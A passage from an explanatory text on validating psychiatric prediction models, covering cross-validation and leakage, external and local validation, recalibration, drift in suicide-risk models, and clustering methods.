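Suppose researchers have 300 patients and want to know how well their model would predict new ones. Ten-fold cross-validation goes as follows.

1. They shuffle the patients and divide them into ten folds of 30.
2. They set the first fold aside and carry out every step of model building on the other 270 patients: filling in missing values, choosing predictors, setting penalties and estimating coefficients.
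3. They use the resulting model to predict the outcomes of the 30 patients they set aside, and compare the predictions with what happened.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other nine folds, so that every patient gets a prediction from a model built without that patient.
5. They average the ten results and build the final model on all 300 patients.

A single shuffle of the data can give a good result by luck, so many teams repeat ten-fold cross-validation with ten different shuffles, which produces 100 models. These models serve only to test the method used to build them, and their average performance estimates how well a final model built the same way would do on new patients from the same source.

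Cross-validation gives a reliable estimate only if every step of building the model, including the choice of predictors, uses only the training patients. For example, a study might have 100 patients, half of whom recovered, and 5,000 brain measurements that have nothing to do with recovery. By chance, about a dozen of the measurements will have a correlation with recovery stronger than 0.3 in these patients. The researchers keep that dozen and cross-validate a model that adds them up. The model will classify nearly 90% of the held-out patients correctly, although it would do no better than chance on new patients. The estimate is too high because the measurements were chosen partly for how well they happened to fit the held-out patients. If the researchers had chosen the measurements again within each training set of 90, the estimated accuracy would have been near 50%.

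Leakage occurs when information about the test patients gets into the building of the model. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, applies the term to any selection of predictors or tuning of settings before the split or outside the training folds. Leakage from tuning is subtler than leakage from selection. Suppose a team tries 20 models, each of which would classify 60% of new patients correctly, and each cross-validated estimate has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 estimates will be about 67% on average, and the team will be tempted to publish that figure. Similar models make similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but it grows with the number and variety of models the team tries. Nested cross-validation corrects for this by using a second, inner round of cross-validation within each training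 set to choose the model, then testing that model on the outer fold, which had no part in the choice.

Few psychiatric researchers have kept model selection and tuning separate from the data they test on. Of the 308 models that Meehan and colleagues reviewed, 64 came from comparing several algorithms and keeping the best. Among the 110 cross-validated models, only 25 had all selection and tuning done inside the training folds or used predictors that the researchers fixed in advance.

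Some leaks remain even in a nested design. Health records often contain many visits by the same person, and if a random split puts some of those visits in the training set and others in the test set, a model can score well by recognising the person. All of a patient's visits therefore have to go in the same set. Timing can also cause a leak. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found studies that collected predictors for some patients right up to their first suicidal event, and for everyone else up to some other date. Clinicians couldn't use such a model because they don't know the date of the event beforehand, but cross-validation will still give it a high score because every fold has the same flaw. Models that read clinical notes, including language models, are especially prone to this error because a note written on the day of an attempt may describe the attempt.

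Even flawless cross-validation within a single trial cannot show how accurate a model will be under different conditions. Patients in one trial meet the same entry criteria, take drugs on the same schedule and see raters with the same training. Because these conditions do not vary between patients, a model cannot learn how they affect outcomes. Splitting the patients into folds does not help, since every fold shares the same conditions.

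### Overfitting, poor transport and the kinds of external validation

An overfitted model does worse even on new patients from the setting where it was built. A model transports poorly when it has learned a real pattern that holds in one setting but not in another, as with the imagined sertraline model that relied on employment. More patients, fewer candidate predictors and stronger penalties reduce overfitting but do little for poor transport, because data from even a million patients in one country would contain only the local pattern. Researchers who want a model to work elsewhere need to use data from several settings or adjust the model in each new one.

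The AUC can also fall when every predicted probability is correct, because patients are harder to rank when they resemble one another. Suppose the predicted log-odds are normally distributed with the same standard deviation among patients with and without the outcome. If that standard deviation is 1, a correct model has an AUC of 0.76. In a specialist clinic whose patients are more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same model has an AUC of 0.64 even though its predictions are still correct. A lower AUC in a new setting therefore does not prove that the model is at fault, which is one more reason to check calibration as well.

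External validation can change the period, the place or the type of care, and each change tests something different.

The least demanding way to test a model on new data is to use later patients from the same service. The staff, forms and referral routes are mostly the same, so this can reveal overfitting and changes over time but little else. Vanderbilt's silent run was a test of this kind. This may be the most relevant test for a large provider that plans to use a model only on its own patients.

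Moving a model to another place changes the population, the language, the health system and often the equipment. *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry* is a review of models that diagnose psychiatric disorders from brain scans, fewer than 16% of which had been tested in an independent sample. Average accuracy was 83% in independent samples from the same country and 73% in samples from other countries. The two averages come from different studies, so the gap doesn't precisely measure the effect of changing countries, but it suggests that two hospitals in one country can be too similar to make a demanding test. In the same review, accuracy averaged 80% in studies that cross-validated by leaving out one person at a time and 77% in studies that used larger folds.

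Moving a model to a different type of care, say from a hospital to general practice or from a trial to routine treatment, usually changes the most factors at once. Patients are less severely ill, the outcome is rarer, and staff record some predictors differently or not at all. When the Vanderbilt group took a civilian hospital model into US Navy primary care, both the population and the type of care changed, so either could have caused a fall in accuracy.

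With data from many sites, researchers can also leave out one whole site at a time, build the model on the others and test it on the missing one. Like ordinary cross-validation, this uses all the data for both building and testing, but it can also show when accuracy depends on conditions particular to one site. It cannot show when accuracy depends on conditions common to all the sites. The practice was rare for a long time. According to *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care*, a Dutch multisite study from 2023, none of the studies in one review of machine learning for suicide had trained a model at one site and evaluated it at another.

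Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no number of tests on outside data can make a model "validated". Patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so a model's performance will vary too. On this view, a study should estimate how much performance varies, and a single good result in a second hospital is not enough to do that.

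### Five antipsychotic trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration of the problem in psychiatry. The aim was to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a trial of an antipsychotic drug. The data, obtained through an archive at Yale University, came from five randomised trials that the drug company Janssen ran between 2004 and 2009 at 194 sites on four continents. All five compared an antipsychotic with placebo and measured symptoms with the 30-item PANSS. They enrolled 1,962 people aged 12 to 81, of whom 1,513 had a score at four weeks.

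The patients differed a good deal between trials. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode (321 with four-week data), two enrolled adults with chronic illness (430 and 481), one enrolled older adults (99) and one enrolled teenagers (182). Remission meant that the main symptoms were mild or absent, and its rate ranged from 24% among older adults to 47% among adults in their first episode.

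Chekroud and colleagues used 217 predictors, all available at the start: demographic facts, psychiatric history, symptom and side-effect ratings, blood and urine tests, the assigned treatment, and terms that let a predictor's effect differ between drug and placebo. They fitted the model with the elastic net, a relative of the LASSO with the penalty

λ × [α(|b₁| + … + |b₂₁₇|) + ((1 − α)/2)(b₁² + … + b₂₁₇²)]

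The absolute-value part is the LASSO penalty. The squared part shrinks the coefficients of correlated predictors together instead of keeping one and dropping the others, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The team chose λ and α from 400 combinations by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. They registered the design in 2016, before they had the data.

They then measured balanced accuracy in four ways.

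| Test | Tests run | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients the model was built on | 5 | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 |
| Cross-validation within the trial | 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 |
| A different trial | 20 | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 |
| Model built on four trials, tested on the fifth | 5 | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 |

Guessing scores 0.50, so the models had an apparent advantage of 0.22. That advantage fell by 0.12 in cross-validation and by a further 0.06 in another trial. Overfitting probably accounts for somewhat more than 0.12 of the loss, since the cross-validated score of 0.60 comes from the same folds that the team used to choose among the 400 penalty settings. The pattern was the same with other definitions of improvement and with a random forest, which overfitted even more.

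Pooling four trials to predict the fifth made no difference to average accuracy. Pooling was meant to help because a model trained on several kinds of patient should rely less on the peculiarities of any one kind.

### Testing the three explanations

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may differ too much between trials, that the trials may not have collected the right kind or amount of data, and that outcomes may depend too heavily on how each trial was run. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that the models used too many predictors for too few patients. The older adults' trial had 24 remissions for 217 predictors, about one for every nine. Even the pooled models had only about two remissions per predictor, compared with the ten recommended by an old rule of thumb.

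Hieronymus and colleagues assembled 18 placebo-controlled trials of risperidone and paliperidone, two closely related antipsychotics, from the same archive. These included the five earlier trials and had four-week outcomes for 4,634 patients. The researchers used just 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo.

Their main experiment separates the effect of the number of predictors from that of differences between trials. They drew random training sets of the size Chekroud and colleagues had used, 1,032 to 1,414 patients, from the pool of 18 trials and tested on other patients from the same pool. With 33 predictors, balanced accuracy averaged 0.58 for the elastic net and 0.61 for the random forest. When they added columns of simulated noise to match the earlier totals of predictors, it fell to 0.54 and 0.53, so useless predictors alone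 were enough to reproduce the disappointing result.

A penalty is meant to suppress useless predictors, and it works when the useful ones are strong. Hieronymus and colleagues simulated data with 10 useful predictors and 90 useless ones. When each useful predictor had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, 400 patients were enough for the elastic net to do as well as theoretically possible. With 50 useful predictors at a correlation of 0.05, 450 useless ones and 1,600 patients, the elastic net reached only 41% of the theoretical optimum. A penalty strong enough to suppress useless predictors also suppresses weak useful ones. The researchers add that if strong linear predictors of outcome existed among the things trials usually record, someone would have found them by now.

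So how do the original three explanations fare?

There is little evidence that accuracy falls because the patients differ too much. Chekroud and colleagues found little sign that predictions carried over even between the most similar trials. The three pairs that beat chance were all among the adult trials, but that pattern did not hold consistently for other definitions of improvement. When Hieronymus and colleagues left out each of their 18 trials in turn, 16 of the results fell within the range expected from leaving out a random group of the same size.

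*The data are of the wrong kind or too few.* Adding patients helped only a little, as an ensemble of five algorithms scored 0.60 when trained on 384 patients and 0.63 when trained on 4,384. Adding different kinds of data looks more promising. The five trials recorded little about patients' social circumstances, which predicted outcomes in an earlier study of first-episode psychosis cited by Chekroud and colleagues. That study's model used unemployment, poor education, functional difficulties and unmet social needs, among other things. Its balanced accuracy was 75% in ordinary cross-validation and 72% when the researchers left out whole sites from the 44 across Europe. Early response to the drug would probably help too, but doctors can observe it only after starting treatment.

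*Outcomes depend on how each trial was run.* Chekroud and colleagues note that large companies and their contractors ran these trials to a common standard, so ordinary clinics should differ far more. Hieronymus and colleagues tested their ensemble on three further trials that had no placebo group, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.68, higher than in the placebo-controlled trials. Those three trials were not a neutral test, because fewer patients dropped out and slightly more recovered, but the result is evidence against the idea that predictions fail whenever the context changes.

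I don't think the overfitting explanation is proved. For the elastic net, all five original leave-one-trial-out results fall within the margin of error of both the 33-predictor model and the noisy one, so test sets of this size can hardly distinguish 0.58 from 0.54. The random forest gives clearer evidence of overfitting, because two of its five original results were worse than expected from the 33-predictor model. Hieronymus and colleagues call even the better figures, 0.63 to 0.68, far from clinically useful, and some of that performance may be trivial. Remission requires a score of 3 or less on eight particular items, so a patient who starts with a 4 on one item and 3 or less on the rest is closer to remission than a patient who starts with a 6 on all eight. A model can use these starting scores to predict remission without learning anything about how drugs work.

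The original study has limits. The trials were small for the purpose, covered one class of drug, and followed patients for four weeks, although treatment for schizophrenia usually lasts years. About a quarter of those enrolled had no four-week score. A model built on a trial where 47% of patients recover can lose balanced accuracy in one where 24% do, merely because its probabilities are too high for the cut-off, even if it ranks patients as well as before. The study also tested predictions of who recovers, not of who benefits from the drug. It shows that cross-validated accuracy in one trial is poor evidence of accuracy in the next, but not that every psychiatric model will fail the same test.

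### What reviewers have found

Meehan and colleagues searched up to September 2020 and found that only 62 of 308 psychiatric models (20%) had been validated on an independent sample. They judged 94.5% of the models to be at high risk of bias, most often because of the analysis. Among models with enough information to calculate it, the median was about four outcome events per candidate predictor. Another 84 models were validated internally only by randomly splitting one sample, which wastes data and tests nothing that cross-validation does not. Eleven models did as well or better outside their original sample, but only four of those were tested on a new sample with more than 100 patients who had the outcome.

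Validation practices have changed slowly. Costa and colleagues reviewed 22 studies from 2022 and 2023 that predicted mental health problems. Four tested their models on external data, and five reported no test on separate patients.

A 2024 review covered externally validated models that predict treatment outcomes in mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders. The reviewers found 28 studies, 11 of which reported calibration as well as discrimination. Pooling 28 models from 21 of the studies gave an average discrimination of 0.72, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.89. The average rose to 0.76 when they excluded studies that reported only accuracy at one cut-off. The spread matters more than the average, because the reviewers expected the discrimination of a new model of this kind to fall between 0.51, which is barely better than chance, and 0.90, which is excellent. They had also taken only the best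 model for each outcome from every study, so 0.76 is probably too high for the field as a whole. Models for depression performed worse than the others. Only two of the 28 studies raised little concern about bias or applicability, and both used information that clinics can easily collect, plain logistic regression and a sound method for missing data.

That search ended in November 2021, and later reviews of particular outcomes are not much more encouraging. Hunt, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of clinical prediction models for psychosis*, searched up to July 2024 for models that predict a first psychotic episode in people already showing early signs. Of the 48 models they found, four were at low risk of bias. Two of those four also used current statistical methods and had been tested on independent data.

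*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, whose search for new validations ran to October 2024, reports that the median AUC fell from 0.82 in development to 0.76 in external validation for models of suicide, and from 0.85 to 0.73 for models of non-fatal self-harm. The median across all models was almost unchanged, at 0.82 in development and 0.81 in external validation, but this includes models that predict either event, whose median rose from 0.79 to 0.85 and which supplied 13 of the 29 validations. The medians also compare different sets of models, because researchers had externally validated only 14 of the 167.

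Calibration held up less well than ranking on new data, as in Vanderbilt's silent run. A set of American models for suicidal behaviour in the 90 days after a clinic visit did well on suicide attempts, but overestimated the risk of suicide death two- to fourfold among the half per cent of patients with the highest predictions. Outside tests are scarce partly because developers had published only 28 of the 167 models in a form that anyone else could use.

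### A model that travelled

In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pessimism was justified. They used the elastic net to predict depression severity from 76 variables in 366 inpatients with depression who had joined research studies at the university hospital in Münster, Germany. They then kept the five most informative variables: overall functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, emotional abuse in childhood, and bodily symptoms. Without refitting the model, they applied it to nine other samples with over 2,600 people, including ordinary inpatients, patients at psychotherapy clinics and participants in a general-population study.

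The correlation between predicted and actual severity was 0.60 across the nine samples. It was highest, 0.73, in ordinary inpatients at the same hospital and lowest, 0.48, in the general population, where only two of the five predictors were available. Richter and colleagues convert the 0.60 to 80% accuracy with the formula 50 + 50 × 0.60, without classifying anyone.

This is good evidence that a model with a few well-chosen predictors and enough patients per predictor can move from research into routine care, but weaker evidence about forecasting. The patients reported their symptoms at about the same time as their personality and bodily complaints, and someone who is very depressed will score high on neuroticism and low on functioning. Dropping those two predictors didn't ruin the model, which is reassuring, but it still estimates current symptoms, not future ones.

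Accuracy fell when the team used the model to predict future severity. Its predictions correlated with severity after treatment at 0.50 across five samples, but at only 0.20 in outpatients whose treatment had lasted about 20 months on average. The researchers built a new model to predict who would still be severely depressed after treatment, the question a clinic would care about most, and tested it by leaving out one site at a time. Only 91 of 790 patients were still severely depressed. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.86 across sites. Richter and colleagues warn against using the model to guide care.

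### Models tuned to one person

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for models that work across patients. Sokół-Szawłowska, Święcicki and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Clinical AI-Based System (MoodMon) for Affective Disorders* that bipolar disorder and depression take such an individual course that comparison with a different group of patients is "not adequate". Each patient's own condition when well serves as the reference instead.

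MoodMon is a phone app that records a patient's answers to three everyday questions each day and analyses vocal features such as pitch and pauses. It alerts the patient and the psychiatrist when these features suggest a change in mental state, but does not indicate the direction of the change. The researchers followed 75 people with bipolar disorder and 25 with recurrent depression in Warsaw and Poznań. They used data from the first year for training. The system sent alerts over the next 16 months, with a threshold set for each patient once there were enough data. Sensitivity was 89.5%, specificity was 98.8%, and 76% of the alerts that psychiatrists could judge were justified.

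The argument has some merit. A model that will only ever be used on one woman needs to be accurate on her later days, not on other people. Comparing her with her own baseline also removes differences between people that have nothing to do with illness, such as a naturally low voice.

The researchers chose MoodMon's 19 voice features and trained its algorithms on all participants' data together, and only the alert threshold is set for each patient. A new patient would therefore start with a model learned from other people. Even a fully personal system uses a common procedure to turn someone's first months of data into a working model, and a clinic needs to know for what proportion of its patients that procedure succeeds. The sample size for that question is the number of patients. MoodMon has 31,865 assessed days but fewer than 100 patients, all chosen because they relapsed often.

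The scoring was also generous. Psychiatrists knew the system had raised an alert when they judged it, which Sokół-Szawłowska and colleagues acknowledge probably inflated the system's apparent usefulness. An alert counted as correct even if something other than the mood disorder explained it, such as stress or physical illness. Nobody was prompted to check on days without an alert, and routine visits were three months apart, so a short episode that the system missed could easily have been recorded as a day without an episode, which would raise the sensitivity. Finally, the team kept training the model during the evaluation, so the figures do not describe any one fixed version of it.

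Other monitoring studies have similar gaps. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review of research with phones and wearable sensors, describes several that relied on cross-validation. With this kind of data, it matters a lot whether the researchers left out days or people. If they left out random days, a model could train on a patient's Monday and Wednesday and then be tested on Tuesday, when the patient's mood was probably much the same.

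In a fair test of a personal model, researchers would fix the procedure, apply it to new patients in another clinic, and let each patient's threshold settle over the first few months. Psychiatrists who could not see the alerts would then assess everyone on a fixed schedule, and the researchers would report the spread of accuracy across patients as well as the average. Sokół-Szawłowska and colleagues are now studying a large group of Spanish speakers, which will at least show whether what the model learned from Polish voices also applies to them.

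## Checking and adjusting a model at each clinic and over time

A clinic that wants to adopt a model has to decide how far to trust results from other places and how much to check for itself. Some researchers want good results in several independent datasets before anyone uses a model, while others think such results are little help in predicting how well it will work at the next clinic.

### What external validation can justify

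*In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome*, a review of models for heart attacks and related emergencies, advises against using a model directly in clinical decisions until it has been validated across several centres and varied populations. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) call external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the setting where it was developed.

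Developers cannot tell from their own data whether a pattern holds only there, as Chekroud and colleagues showed using antipsychotic trials. Most clinics have too few patients and too little statistical help to find such a fault themselves, so someone has to look for it before the tool reaches them.

A model that does well at several clinics may still do poorly at the next. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of death from covid-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled ratio of observed to predicted deaths (O/E) was 0.65, but the expected range for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital could see anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many.

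Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each site should test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly. Their main premise is that many models use operational inputs, meaning facts about how a service delivers care. They would ask how a model could predict hospital readmission equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai when patients, care and record-keeping differ so much. They add that a model's usefulness depends on what local staff do with its output, and that a single test goes out of date. Researchers also tend to choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the clinics that will use the model.

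This argument is stronger for some models than for others. A researcher interviewed by HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, said that a model based on biology must generalise to convince him, but a model of hospital operations need not. Most psychiatric models that run on health records are closer to models of hospital operations. Vanderbilt's suicide model, for example, uses earlier hospital visits, diagnostic codes and prescriptions, which all depend partly on local habits.

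Local validation is hardest when the outcome is rare. Vanderbilt recorded 129 suicide attempts during its 296-day silent run. At that rate, a large medical centre would need nearly two and a half years to collect the 380 or so events needed to estimate O/E precisely. A clinic with 2,000 patients a year and an attempt rate of 0.5% would need 38 years. For an outcome that 30% of patients have, the same clinic would need only about 900 patients, or less than six months of intake.

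In research for Health Education England's *Local validation*, interviewees doubted that every health service could sustain local testing. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that licences may forbid a clinic from recalibrating a commercial model. Local testing also doesn't help a clinic choose which of many published models to test.

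Part of the disagreement comes from the word "validated". *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may mistake it for approval for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model earns that label, but they still want more external validation, then a local study before a model is used and monitoring afterwards.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review about surgical patients, offers a workable rule that the evidence for a tool should match how widely it will be used and the consequences of using it. Under this rule, a large hospital system that builds a model for itself can rely mainly on local tests. A company that sells a suicide model to hundreds of small clinics needs results from many sites, because each clinic will never see enough events to produce its own. The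 clinics can still use their data to catch large errors.

### Silent running

In silent running, the tool scores current patients, but clinicians don't see the scores, and the team later compares the scores with the patients' outcomes. Youssef and colleagues suggest testing the model on a site's past records, then running it silently, then tuning it on the data from the silent run. A site with no past records can start with the silent run.

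Vanderbilt's run produced 115,905 scores, about 392 a day. Walsh and colleagues recalibrated on one half of the run and checked the result on the other. This precaution matters because adjusted probabilities nearly always fit the data used to adjust them.

Besides missing data and poor calibration, a silent run can reveal slow software and how many flags staff would have to handle each day. It cannot show whether clinicians would make better decisions with the model, a limit that *High Time for Pathology AI* also notes for tools that read tissue samples. It also cannot show what would happen to patients without care. Walsh and colleagues suggest that their model did badly in the psychiatric part of the hospital partly because staff there already treat suicidal patients, which changes the outcomes the model is meant to predict.

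Silent trials have no agreed standard. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, describes wide variation in what researchers call a silent trial and in how they report one. A claim that a tool passed a silent trial therefore means little unless it comes with the number of events and the criteria for passing.

### A new intercept, a new slope or a new model

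When a check shows that the probabilities are wrong, the clinic can adjust the model in three ways, each needing more data than the last. A logistic regression model calculates a patient's risk p from the predictors x₁ to xₖ:

logit(p) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Call the right-hand side L. The adjustments, the first two of which apply the calibration intercept and slope as corrections, are:

1. A new intercept: logit(new risk) = δ + L. The clinic estimates one number, δ.
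2. A new intercept and slope: logit(new risk) = α + βL. The clinic estimates two numbers, α and β.
3. Refitting: the clinic estimates a and every b again from its own patients.

The first two also work for a random forest or any other model that produces a probability, with L set to the logit of that probability. As long as β is positive, they do not change the order of the patients, so they cannot improve the AUC.

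Suppose a model predicts relapse within a year of recovery from depression, and 40% of patients in its training data relapsed. A clinic applies it to 300 patients. The predictions again average 40%, but only 60 patients (20%) relapse. To correct the intercept, the clinic adds the δ that makes the 300 new predictions sum to 60. This δ is −1.08, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of relapse by 0.34. Subtracting logit(40%) from logit(20%) gives −0.98, which would leave the average prediction slightly too high, at 21.5%, because patients differ in risk.

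| Patients | Original prediction | Number who relapsed | With new intercept | With new intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 12 | 8% | 12% |
| 100 | 40% | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| 100 | 60% | 29 | 34% | 29% |

The new intercept corrects the average, but the predictions are still too low for the lowest-risk patients and too high for the highest-risk ones. Adding a slope of 0.62 fixes that. If the clinic offers monthly check-ups to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, 200 patients qualify under the original model, 100 with the new intercept, and none with the new intercept and slope.

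But with only 60 relapses, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.2 to 1.0, so the clinic can't be confident that the slope needs changing. A cautious clinic would adopt the new intercept, treat the third group as borderline, and estimate the slope again with more patients.

The clinic should also find out why its relapse rate is half the expected one. Its patients may be less ill in ways the model does not measure, or its care may be better. But its records may also be missing relapses that other hospitals treat, in which case the adjustment could make correct predictions wrong.

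The Oxford validation of OxSATS shows how several causes can overlap. Lagerberg and colleagues found fewer suicides than the Swedish model predicted, but the two countries recorded mental illness differently. Swedish registers listed diagnoses for 44% of patients, while Oxford staff recorded only problems linked to the self-harm, which they noted in 15%. Since mental illness raises the predicted risk, this difference probably lowered the English predictions and hid some of the overestimate. Recalibration brought O/E to 1.00, but the researchers appear to have adjusted and checked the model on the same patients, which almost guarantees that result. They warn that cut-offs chosen for the original predictions no longer apply after recalibration.

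### When refitting makes a model worse

Refitting a model can do harm when new data are scarce. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*. They built a score from American high-school students' answers to 14 questions in a 2015 survey, on topics such as bullying, sadness and sleep, and applied it to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys. They then compared the three adjustments using between 250 and 4,000 new records, repeated each comparison 50 times, and tested the results on students from other sampling areas.

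With 250 records, which typically contained 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. In all 50 repetitions for every survey, changing only the intercept gave better rankings and smaller errors than refitting. With 1,000 records, changing the intercept achieved close calibration in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. In 2021 the original score was already well calibrated, and updating it mostly added noise.

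The calibration slope stayed near 1 in every survey, which favoured the simple adjustment because refitting had little to correct. The score also identifies students who report an attempt in the past year, so it isn't a forecast. However, researchers also saw little improvement when they refitted REACH VET, a suicide model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, for veterans involved with the legal system. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, the PPV rose from 11.7% to 12.4% and the share of missed cases fell from 55.1% to 52.7%. Neither change was statistically significant.

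Refitting makes more sense when a site has plenty of events and its records are of a different kind from those used to build the original model. In *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, a Boston team sent its code to other American health systems, which used it to fit models to their own patients' data. The team recommends sharing the procedure for building a model instead of the finished model.

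### How psychiatric models drift

A model that fits a clinic today may not fit it in five years. This drift changes the model's accuracy across the whole service, so it is a different problem from a patient moving between subgroups during treatment.

New diagnostic codes can change the meaning of both predictors and outcomes. American health systems replaced the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases with the tenth in October 2015. At Vanderbilt, reviewers confirmed 58% of coded suicide attempts under the old codes and more than 90% under the new ones, so the same label described a different set of patients after the change.

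Changes in which patients a tool scores can matter even more. Davis and colleagues tracked Vanderbilt's model after it went live. For about a year, clinicians had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. After the hospital extended the model to a much broader population in February 2021, that number rose to 136, though it was still only 22 among the kind of patients the model had originally scored.

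Telehealth could change a model's inputs even if patients' health stays the same. If a service moves to video appointments, patients may attend more often and miss fewer visits, so a missed visit no longer indicates the same risk. New drugs create a similar problem for Vanderbilt's model, which groups medicines by class and cannot use a drug from a class absent from its training data to predict risk. If the new drug replaces an older one that signalled severe illness, the model may underestimate the risk of patients who switch.

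The largest studies of drift found less of it than these mechanisms might suggest. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* tested models from seven American health systems after the change of codes. These are the models that overestimated suicide deaths among the highest-risk patients. *Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery* (Simon, Cruz and colleagues, 2023) followed a model of self-harm and suicide through about 13.1 million later visits in four systems.

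| Outcome and setting | Original AUC | Later AUC | Later calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt after a specialist visit, seven systems | 0.851 | 0.862 | 17.4% predicted and 12.0% observed in the highest-risk group |
| Suicide death after a specialist visit, seven systems | 0.861 | 0.806 | 0.84% predicted and 0.48% observed in the highest-risk group |
| Self-harm or suicide, four systems | 0.851 | 0.840 to 0.849 | Similar to the original |
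| Attempt reported in the school survey | 0.859 | 0.852 to 0.860 | O/E from 0.83 to 1.02 |

The models for suicide attempts kept their ranking ability even though patients' records had changed considerably. For instance, the share of specialist patients with a recorded anxiety disorder rose from 62% to 80%. Ranking ability fell more clearly for suicide deaths, but the later sample contained only 356 deaths. Simon and colleagues also built a new model for each year from 2015 to 2019, and none did better than the old one.

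These results come from large health systems with consistent records, and drift may be greater at smaller services. The data in the studies of health visits end in 2019 or earlier, before the pandemic moved much of psychiatric care online.

Calibration usually drifts more than discrimination, in psychiatry and elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death after heart surgery whose average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over a decade, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its discrimination, measured by AUC, showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the worsening calibration.

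Ma and colleagues recommend checking the model after any change in coding, sampling or data collection, and setting the acceptable error in advance based on how the clinic uses the predictions. Statistical significance is a poor trigger for action because a very large sample can make a trivial error significant. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations pool their data for monitoring, and add that clinicians may notice a failing tool before the problem shows in the statistics. Whoever updates the model must also track versions and document changes, as medical-device rules generally require.

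### When a tool prevents the events it predicts

Monitoring gets harder once staff act on the scores, because preventing the predicted outcome makes a tool look less accurate. Take the imagined suicide tool that flags 5,225 of 100,000 patients, including 250 who would attempt suicide without help. If follow-up prevents one in five of those attempts, the flagged group has 200 attempts and the measured PPV falls from 4.8% to 3.8%. Sensitivity appears to fall from 50% to 44%, because the 250 attempts among unflagged patients make up more of the total. O/E drops from 1 to 0.90.

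If the clinic responds by changing the model's intercept, everyone's predicted risk falls by about a tenth, including that of unflagged patients whose risk has not changed. A patient whose risk without help is 2.1% now gets a prediction of 1.9%, which is below the 2% threshold, and so loses the help that was keeping the rate down.

Outcome data alone cannot separate this effect from ordinary drift. Davis and colleagues found that the O/E of a readmission model at Vanderbilt began to fall in the last year of monitoring, and noted that this could mean either better care or worse calibration. Walsh and colleagues propose including the available interventions in the model so that it accounts for the help a patient receives. This requires reliable records of who got help, and it is subject to the bias described earlier, because staff give more help to the patients who worry them most.

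A clinic could instead hide a random share of the scores from clinicians and use those patients as a comparison group. That is hard to justify if the help prompted by the scores works, and if it doesn't work, there is little effect on outcomes to measure. A less troubling option is to introduce the tool in stages and have the clinics still waiting for it run it without showing clinicians the scores.

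The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Simon and colleagues studied four health systems that were introducing suicide prevention programmes, and the accuracy of the researchers' model barely changed during those years. The programmes may have prevented few events, or may have reached patients at every level of predicted risk.

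## Testing whether learned subgroups exist

No record shows which subgroup a patient belongs to, so researchers who report learned subgroups have to show that patients form groups at all and that other researchers would find the same groups in other patients.

### How algorithms form groups

K-means is one of the most common methods. The researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm proceeds as follows.

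1. It places k centres among the patients, usually at random.
2. It assigns each patient to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of its patients.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no patient changes group.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every patient in a separate group and keeps merging the two closest groups until only one remains. The researcher then chooses which stage's groups to use. Definitions of "closest" vary. Ward's method, a common choice, merges the pair that adds least to the spread within groups.

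Latent class analysis assumes that a set number of hidden classes produced the data. Each class has its own probability for every symptom, so insomnia might affect 90% of patients in one class and 20% in another. The algorithm finds the class sizes and symptom probabilities that make the observed data most likely, then calculates each patient's chance of belonging to each class.

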